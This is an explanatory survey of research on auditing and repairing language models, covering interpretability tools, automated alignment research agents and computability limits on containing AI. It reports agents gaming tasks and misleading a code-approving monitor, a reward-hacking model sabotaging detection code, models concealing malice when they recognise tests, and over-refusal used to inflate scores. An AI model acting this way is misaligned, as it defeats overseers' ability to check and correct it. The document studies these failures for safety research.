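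The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find with white-box tools, because narrow training can leave clear traces in a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether tools that help on such models would also help with behaviours that arise on their own.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without an auditor, whether the tools' output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not make the auditor more successful.

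One reason is that the auditor didn't use the unassisted tools enough. In two thirds of the attempts where unassisted text completion was available, the auditor never tried it. When it used unassisted prefilling, it often made the target start with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. The assisted tools removed this problem because the second model supplied the variety.

A tool can also waste the auditor's time. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor investigated these instead of continuing a search that might have worked. When the auditor had summaries of test conversations from Petri, a separate auditing agent, it asked the target about a third as many questions of its own and overlooked behaviours that it usually found with chat alone.

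Even with good evidence, an auditor has to think of the right explanation. On the model that stored test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the programs contained stored answers. An auditor that already suspected they did could have confirmed it quickly.

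Better auditors may get more from the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a stronger one might need less help. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that agents still get no clear gains from activation oracles, one of the better white-box tools in AuditBench.

### When a model's own explanation is enough

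A white-box tool might also seem more useful than it is if it reveals only what the model would have said if simply asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates what a tool adds from what asking the model would reveal. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each case listed ten facts, and each copy followed a random rule that depended on one to four of them.

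A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third had no training in explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without extra information, and had to predict the model's decisions in other cases.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's decision in a new case $X$. The gain in the best possible accuracy from adding $W$ is

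$$0 \leq \text{gain} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The term $I$ is the information the tool gives about the decision beyond what the agent could already work out. If the explanation states the full rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help. The gain is never negative because a perfect agent can ignore a useless tool, but the auditor in AuditBench often failed to do so.

The table shows the agents' accuracy in predicting decisions:

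| Information | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

The model's explanations of its decisions, when truthful, helped more than any white-box tool. When they weren't truthful, the best tool was *relevance patching*, which estimates how much each fact in the input contributed to the decision. It raised accuracy by about four or five points. The agent that relied on false explanations did slightly worse than one given only the ten decisions.

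Zhong and colleagues also examined why sparse autoencoders didn't help. In a set of car-buying models, whether a fact was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in the autoencoders' scores. A feature for a car's colour might be active whenever the model reads the colour, even if the colour has no effect on the decision, so an active feature doesn't show what the model acts on.

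Looking inside the model helped most when the agent had little other evidence. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about ten points for the models without truthful explanations. But a simple program with no access to the model's internals came close to relevance patching, with accuracy between 76.3% and 78.5%. It took a majority vote among rules of the right general form that fitted the ten decisions. Knowing what kind of rule to look for was nearly as useful as seeing inside the model, though auditors of real models seldom know what kind to look for.

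These models are very small and follow artificial rules, yet no method did well on the hardest ones. When a decision depended on four facts, the agents were right only 57% to 61% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve the auditor. After 78 experiments in about 25 hours, the auditor was only one or two points better than relevance patching.

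### Asking another model what the activity means

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question in plain English, such as "What is the assistant's secret word?" It answers in plain English, so the auditor doesn't have to interpret lists of features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained each oracle from a copy of the model it would read. They scaled that model's activations to match the oracle's own and inserted them at placeholder words in the question.

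The training used about a million questions with known answers. Some were about the instructions the target had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. A third kind required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the place the activations came from, and researchers can produce any number of these from ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on harder questions using models with planted secrets. In one test, the target gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the target follows a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method in two of the three tests with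 secrets.

An oracle could get some answers right by reconstructing the text the target was reading and answering from that. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people and gave them only a person's name. The oracles for open models correctly stated a fact such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. Those facts were not in the text, so the oracles must have got some information from the activations.

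Most of the answers in that test were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say the oracles often answer even when they have little basis for it, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. A later paper, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), also lists invented details and vagueness among the oracles' problems. Researchers can look up the right answer when the secret was planted, but they usually can't with a real model. The oracle is then like the reporter in the vault example, trained on questions people can answer and used for ones they can't.

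*Natural language autoencoders* presents a way to check descriptions of a model's activations without already knowing the correct descriptions. One model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain a good deal of information about it.

A description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be partly false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having a model score different descriptions of the same activation. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent alternatives with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

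The claims that this check misses may be the ones a corrector cares about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description that says the model believes someone is testing it. The activation might only register that the prompt looks artificial, and the available checks would give the same results either way. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found ways to reduce false claims and improve results on auditing tasks. They also found that training for too long can make the autoencoders worse at some of those tasks.

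### Whether a model is its own best diagnostician

A model might not need an outside interpreter if it could report on its own activity. Binder and colleagues argued in 2024 that models have some *privileged access* to themselves, which helps them predict their own outputs better than an outsider could. Later experiments tested whether models can also report what happens inside them.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Lindsey (2025), tested this by adding the direction for a concept, such as "oceans", to a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because the experimenter knows which concept was added, a correct answer is hard to dismiss as a plausible invention. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. *Introspection or entropy?*, a sceptical re-examination, notes that this was with the best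 choice of layer and injection strength.

Models seem better at detecting that something is wrong than at diagnosing it. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. But when Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the models could often detect an injection but not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple.

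Training improves self-diagnosis a great deal. Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of interventions on a target model. One task was to say what the target would answer after activation patching. In another, the target had received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to say how the answer would change without the hint. The target in the table is Qwen3-8B, and the figures are percentages of fully correct predictions:

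| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

So the trained Qwen model was better than the trained Llama model at explaining Qwen's behavior. Without training, though, Qwen explained its own behavior very poorly, reporting that a hint affected its answer in only 8.6% of cases when the true share was about half.

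A closely related model can have nearly the same advantage. Li and colleagues scored several models' descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations by how well they predicted where similar activations would occur. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 on itself, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 49.3. Qwen3-8B scored 21.1, and Llama-3.1-70B, though much larger, scored 33.8. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar each model's activations are to the target's.

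This complicates the choice of a corrector, because a copy of the writer is similar enough to interpret the writer's activity better but also tends to miss the same errors, which makes it a worse reviewer. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high, since a model trained to explain itself can still be wrong.

There may also be a limit to what any model can report about itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), presents evidence that only a small part of a model's activity is available for it to put into words. They find this part with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they calculate

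$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}\right],$$

the average effect, over a thousand texts, of a small change in an activation $h$ on the final activations at that word and later ones. Multiplying an activation by $J$ gives an estimate of its influence on the model's output, which the researchers turn into a ranked list of words that it tends to make the model say.

The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it showed the model noticing a bug in code and recognising that a web page contained an attempt to manipulate it. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to exploit biases in how its training was scored, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one inclined to write malicious code.

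In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model had recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations from the model's activations, it sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. A black-box tester, who can't edit activations, would have had to make the test realistic enough that the model didn't recognise it, which is hard to do.

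In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it approximate and incomplete. They knew what the two misaligned models had learned to do, which made "reward" and "trick" easy to recognise as signs of it. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick out the important words from long lists and work out what they meant, which the agent in AuditBench often got wrong.

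## Repairing a model by retraining it

An auditor who finds the cause of a fault still has to correct the fault, usually by training the model further. The auditor has to specify, through examples or a reward, what the model should do differently, but doesn't have to know which parts of the model produce the fault.

Someone still has to produce the examples or the reward, and choose a training method that changes the intended behavior without damaging other behaviors. Machines have gradually taken over much of both jobs.

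### Training a model on its own revisions

For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it requests that tend to draw out harmful answers, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model criticised its answer against a written principle, picked at random from a list of 16, and then rewrote the answer. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

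The fine-tuned model was then trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model gave the probability that each was better according to one of the principles. Another model learned to predict these judgments, and its predictions served as the reward. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, while AI supplied those for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting models were less harmful than models trained only on human comparisons.

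Small models revised their answers better when they wrote a criticism first, but large models did about as well without one. So the repair needed a principle and a model that could revise well, but little written diagnosis of what was wrong. The reward was the weak point, because models trained on it for too long became harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their answers, presumably because such answers scored well.

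### Agents that search for a training method

People designed the training procedure for Constitutional AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents designed the training instead. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a much weaker model's answers. They tried to raise the "performance gap recovered", which is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves.

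Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work, and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then recovered 97% in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about \$18,000. They did best when each started from a different vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Without these suggestions they soon settled on similar ideas, and they made much less progress when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow.

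The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not seen, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the programming results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic notes that it tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way, but also that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work with.

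Some agents tried to game the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Another was supposed to have the model judge whether programs were correct, but found that it could run them against tests and read off the results. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Both tricks produce right answers, so someone had to check how the agents had obtained their answers as well as how they scored.

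The full report on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. The kind of research matters a good deal, because a server that held the right answers could score every idea automatically. Anthropic chose the problem for that reason and says that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

### Ten failures with a score for each

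Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved from weak teachers to specific kinds of misbehaviour. They took ten failures for which public benchmarks exist and set five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on each for up to 48 hours. The models under repair were open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent could read a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled, and then repeated the same loop:

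1. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper, before seeing any results.
2. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The approved code trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could build on it.

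For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that the training closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the results. A method that closes 60%, 50% and 40% of the gap on three benchmarks gets $\sqrt[3]{0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 49\%$. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks gets zero. This rule makes it hard to score well by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

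| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
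| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The rows use different models and different tests, so the percentages don't rank the failures by difficulty. The reward hacking benchmarks test whether a small model chases a score it has been shown or tampers with a scoring rubric. These are only some of the ways a coding agent can cheat on its tests, so the 96% doesn't show that agents can now retrain coding models to stop storing test answers.

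Chen and colleagues then tested the repairs in ways the agents had not. They had held back one benchmark for each failure, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also used Petri, the auditing agent, which improvises conversations designed to provoke the failure, and the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. The same training methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion weights.

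The hidden benchmarks are designed to test the same mechanism as the visible ones, using new material. Chen and colleagues think that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different faults, and that a repair for one may not help with the other. So the hidden benchmarks can show that a repair works on unfamiliar examples of a fault, but they don't test for related faults.

### What the search finds when the score is too narrow

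The results depended heavily on having several benchmarks. When one team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

Three more teams each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods had almost no effect on the others. These teams also found that a model can score well by refusing requests indiscriminately. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, while the acceptable ones closed 43%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this problem and rejected such methods automatically, but this kind of check works only for side effects that someone has foreseen.

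Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a better repair. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited methods from across the ranking on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom of the ranking raised this to 8.1, and one in the middle lowered it to 5.4. The top-ranked method scored 5.7, which is within random variation of the middle one. The final part of the search may have improved the benchmark scores without changing how the model behaves in open-ended conversation, though four methods are too few to be sure.

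Every winning method also made its model worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the ten failures. The method for repairing reward hacking also lowered its model's score in school mathematics by 10 points. The models still passed the capability check because its tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", but the main results are the same in both versions, and the earlier one already limited its conclusion to well-characterised failures. The new version also adds "largely" to the claim that the repairs preserve general capability, which fits the losses in following instructions, and changes the human researchers' "methods" to "one-shot methods".

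### How much the agents knew about the causes

The short papers show what the agents thought they were repairing. Before repair, the model in the deception study answered Canberra when asked plainly for the capital of Australia. If the prompt mentioned a document that gave Sydney and asked the model to continue, it also gave Sydney. The agent that devised the best method reasoned that the model had learned the correct answer and that the framing changed what it reported.

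The agent built pairs of training examples that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. The model learned from them to correct the statement when it was false and continue from it when it was true. Training the model to ignore any text added to a question would have made it ignore legitimate instructions too.

This is quite a good causal hypothesis, but the agent didn't have to confirm it. If it had been wrong and the training had worked anyway, the method would still have won. In such a search, testing a mistaken hypothesis takes half an hour of training.

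The agents also borrowed knowledge of causes from other people's research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the literature. The winning method produced cleaner answers to imitate by steering the model's activations away from the direction associated with sycophancy. Chen and colleagues tested how much this helped by restricting what the agents could do:

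| What the agents could use | Sycophancy gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training towards a fixed copy of the model's own predictions | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the gain came from a better training objective, which requires no knowledge of what goes on inside the model. The rest came mainly from steering, which requires finding a direction inside the model that influences the behaviour. A literature survey also seemed to help. Without internet access, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap when they had the survey and 20.7% when they didn't, though each figure comes from a single run. So the agents didn't need to confirm the cause of this model's fault, but they did use tools that researchers had developed by studying causes in other models.

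### Why the contest with human researchers was uneven

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents closed 67%. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

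Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the 85% is an average over the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average over all the human proposals. Claude's best method was about 20% better than the best human proposal.

The agents also got feedback during their work, trying about 150 methods per failure and seeing the score each time, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed. Scoring by geometric mean makes this difference matter more, because an idea that helps on two benchmarks and slightly hurts a third scores zero. An agent can see which benchmark caused the zero and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

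Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the result, because scores depend partly on luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. The agents cost about \$4 an hour, compared with \$150 for the researchers.

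A fairer test of what people add is whether their ideas help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups performed about equally well. But all the agents had read the survey of human research, so the result shows only that the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to begin.

An automated monitor reviewed the transcripts for all 1,601 methods and found that agents had cheated in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one cheat, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result.

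These are only the cases the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspicious transcript, so it was judging copies of itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Anthropic says this might not hold for future models.

### Repairing a slightly stronger model

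In most of the study, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment-related training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. On an index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158.

Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once, because a repair for one can worsen another. It could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples, which came from simple templates and public datasets.

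This is probably the study's most important result and one of the hardest to interpret. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, measured by the kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for. Anthropic's own training has to address many problems that the audit doesn't measure, so the similar scores don't mean that 2,400 examples could replace that training.

A similar search on an open model with 32 billion weights shows how much can depend on the extra checks. Over a week, the agents' best accepted solution scored 22 out of 100 across ten safety measures. Another solution scored 48 and did better on nine of the ten, but it failed the researchers' checks because the model refused harmless requests more often. Of the 73 solutions that failed a check, 69 failed the one on refusing harmless requests.

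Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers would need to know this, because reinforcement learning can itself make a model misaligned.

### Repairs that began with a cause

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

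The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled a chat, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. A corrector that tested the model only in conversations would have concluded that the repair had succeeded.

Training on a wider range of situations did help, as did preventing the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a stranger remedy, based on a hypothesis about the cause. The model may have learned from its original training text that cheaters tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so learning to cheat would push it towards a bad character in general. If so, the damage should be smaller when cheating doesn't imply untrustworthiness.

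To test this, they used *inoculation prompting*: during reinforcement learning, they added a line to the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of its attempts, but its misalignment in other tests fell by 75% to 90%. Because the amount of cheating hardly changed, the cheating alone can't explain the wider misbehaviour, and how the model interpreted it seems to matter a lot. As in the Countdown-Code study, this causal evidence came from varying the training.

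Tan and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example. They fine-tuned a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model still wrote in capitals, but in English. The instruction had already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to make Spanish a general habit.

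The example also suggests that a model trained this way may well go back to Spanish when a prompt resembles the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can likewise hide misalignment behind triggers in the context. If so, some of the 75% to 90% might have become harder to find instead of disappearing. Inoculation also doesn't stop the cheating during training, so developers still have to deal with that separately.

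*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a model's activations. The researchers start with the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model writes prompts that bring the trait out and others that suppress it. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

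Adding $v$ to the activations makes the model show more of the trait, so the direction affects the trait and isn't just a sign of it. After fine-tuning on various kinds of flawed data, models whose activations had moved further along $v$ showed more of the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

One way to counter the trait is to subtract $v$ whenever the model is in use. This works, but it can reduce the model's general ability, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers found that it was better to *add* $v$ during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Because the added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, training on the flawed data changes the weights less in that direction. The model then picks up less of the trait and keeps more of its general ability.

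These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and a corrector has to name a trait before it can look for its direction. This knowledge is also fairly shallow, because it identifies a direction that produces sycophancy but doesn't explain how the model computes anything. Even so, a corrector can use it before the fault appears, whereas the agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study needed a model that already had a measurable fault.

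### When the score points the wrong way

The ten repairs count against the strong form of the proposition for system correction. The repairs were partial, but the agents made them by measuring the results of many attempts, without first finding out what caused each fault.

The cheating model shows where this approach can go wrong. If the automated researchers had worked on that model with only conversational benchmarks, ordinary safety training would have scored well, even on a hidden benchmark made of different conversations. They would have stopped searching with the sabotage still in place. Benchmarks for reward hacking might not have led them to inoculation either. If they had scored each method by how often the model cheated during training, inoculation would have looked like a complete failure, with a cheating rate of over 99%. Its benefit appears only in tests of other behaviour, and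 the researchers who tested it had reason to look there because they suspected that cheating affects a model's character more widely.

That doesn't establish the weak form, however. A corrector could have noticed the sabotage by testing the model as an agent, without any theory of where it came from, and more varied safety training also reduced it. Because the researchers knew the cause, they could tell which tests mattered and think of an easy remedy. A corrector without that knowledge has to test more widely, and can still miss a fault that appears only in situations nobody thought to test.

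## What can be proved about a corrected system

A mathematical proof can cover situations that nobody thought to test, because a single proof can apply to infinitely many inputs. A corrector that could prove its repair correct would not have to guess where the remaining faults might appear. Logicians have known since the 1930s that such proofs have limits. These limits mostly affect a corrector that has to judge every possible system or that accepts nothing less than certainty, though some researchers have concluded that no machine can guarantee the safety of another, or of its own successor.

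### Why no program can check every program

In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program, $H$, could do this. A programmer could then write a second program that runs $H$ on its own code, then loops forever if $H$ predicts it will stop and stops if $H$ predicts it will loop. $H$ is wrong about this program either way, so $H$ can't exist. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem and say it is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure always answers it correctly in a finite time.

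In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on the program's behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. Rice's theorem applies to "sorts every list correctly" but not to "is under 1,000 lines long", which concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting the lines.

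To see why, suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it sorts every list correctly. To find out whether some program $T$ stops on an input $I$, write a new program that takes a list and does two things:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$ and ignores the result.
2. It sorts the list by a method that works.

If $T$ stops on $I$, the new program sorts every list correctly. Otherwise, it never reaches step 2 and sorts nothing. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether $T$ stops on $I$, which no procedure can do in general. Some properties, such as never printing a swear word, also hold for a program that is stuck forever. For those properties, the proof changes step 2 so that it does the forbidden thing instead.

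### Deciding whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They imagine a control program that examines a system $R$ and its input $D$, and lets the system run if and only if it won't harm people. The control program needs a function $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ that gives the right answer every time. They then define a program called HaltHarm, which runs $T$ on $I$ and afterwards carries out an action that harms people. Running $T$ has no effect on the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when $T$ stops:

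$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ stops on } I.$$

A working Harm function would solve the halting problem, so none can exist. To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, could run any program, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that nobody can be certain of containing it. At best, a checker's error rate could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

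This conclusion is modest by itself, since people accept small risks from aircraft and medicines. Judging whether the risk from a particular AI system is small requires empirical safety assessments, and computability theory helps little with that.

The control program in the proof also has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious control program, which could reject HaltHarm simply because its code contains a harmful action, without finding out whether $T$ stops. It would block some programs that would never have reached the harmful action, but nobody would get hurt. Many compilers already work this way, rejecting any program that might misuse memory, including some that wouldn't. This is harder to do with a real AI system because its harmful actions aren't labelled as harmful.

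*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies extreme risks, makes a more general objection. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but developers have to check only the particular programs they intend to use. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have likewise proved that a whole operating system is correctly implemented.

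One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since come to support this reply. They discuss *busy beavers*, the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping, for a given number of internal states. No general procedure can identify them. When they wrote, the best five-state machine anyone had found stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether it was the busy beaver, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of the others. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it is, and checked the proof by computer. But Alfonseca and colleagues are right that the methods needed become more complicated without limit as the machines get bigger.

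The two sides also disagree about what a superintelligent machine must be able to do. CSER says developers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this argument, and think a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted enough for existing methods of proof to apply. Neither side offers much evidence, and the answer may well depend on the machine's design.

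CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle. This is less reassuring for trained systems, because training a model against a checker can partly replace that effort. The program that defeats $H$ works by running $H$ on itself. The code Claude Opus 4 wrote to look up which test was running is crudely similar.

### Systems designed for checking

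In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and propose building only systems for which a procedure can. Their main requirement is that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network already meets it, since it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. If the input has $L$ bits, a checker could in principle examine the output for all $2^L$ possible inputs.

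Testing every possible prompt of 100 characters, or 800 bits, would take more than $10^{240}$ runs. The question is decidable, but nobody could answer it this way. Similarly, the halting problem is strictly speaking decidable for any real computer because its memory is finite, but a million bits of memory can be in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different states, which is too many to check in practice.

Melo and colleagues suggest the less demanding approach of checking each output as it appears. A judge function $J(i, o)$ approves or rejects output $o$ for input $i$. If it rejects $o$, the system gives a stock reply that the judge always approves. The combined system provably never gives an output that the judge rejects, however the network inside it works.

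This guarantee holds even if nobody understands the system, but it is useful only if $J$ judges correctly. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written $J$, and say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. If a judge looks only at outputs and doesn't know what a file does, it would approve downloading the file even if that let an intruder in.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to agents, which call a language model in a loop. The loop may never end, and a series of steps that each pass the judge may add up to something nobody would have approved. As a remedy, Melo and colleagues propose a mechanism, such as a counter, that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. A counter is easy to add, but they point out that stopping only makes a system's alignment decidable and doesn't make the system aligned.

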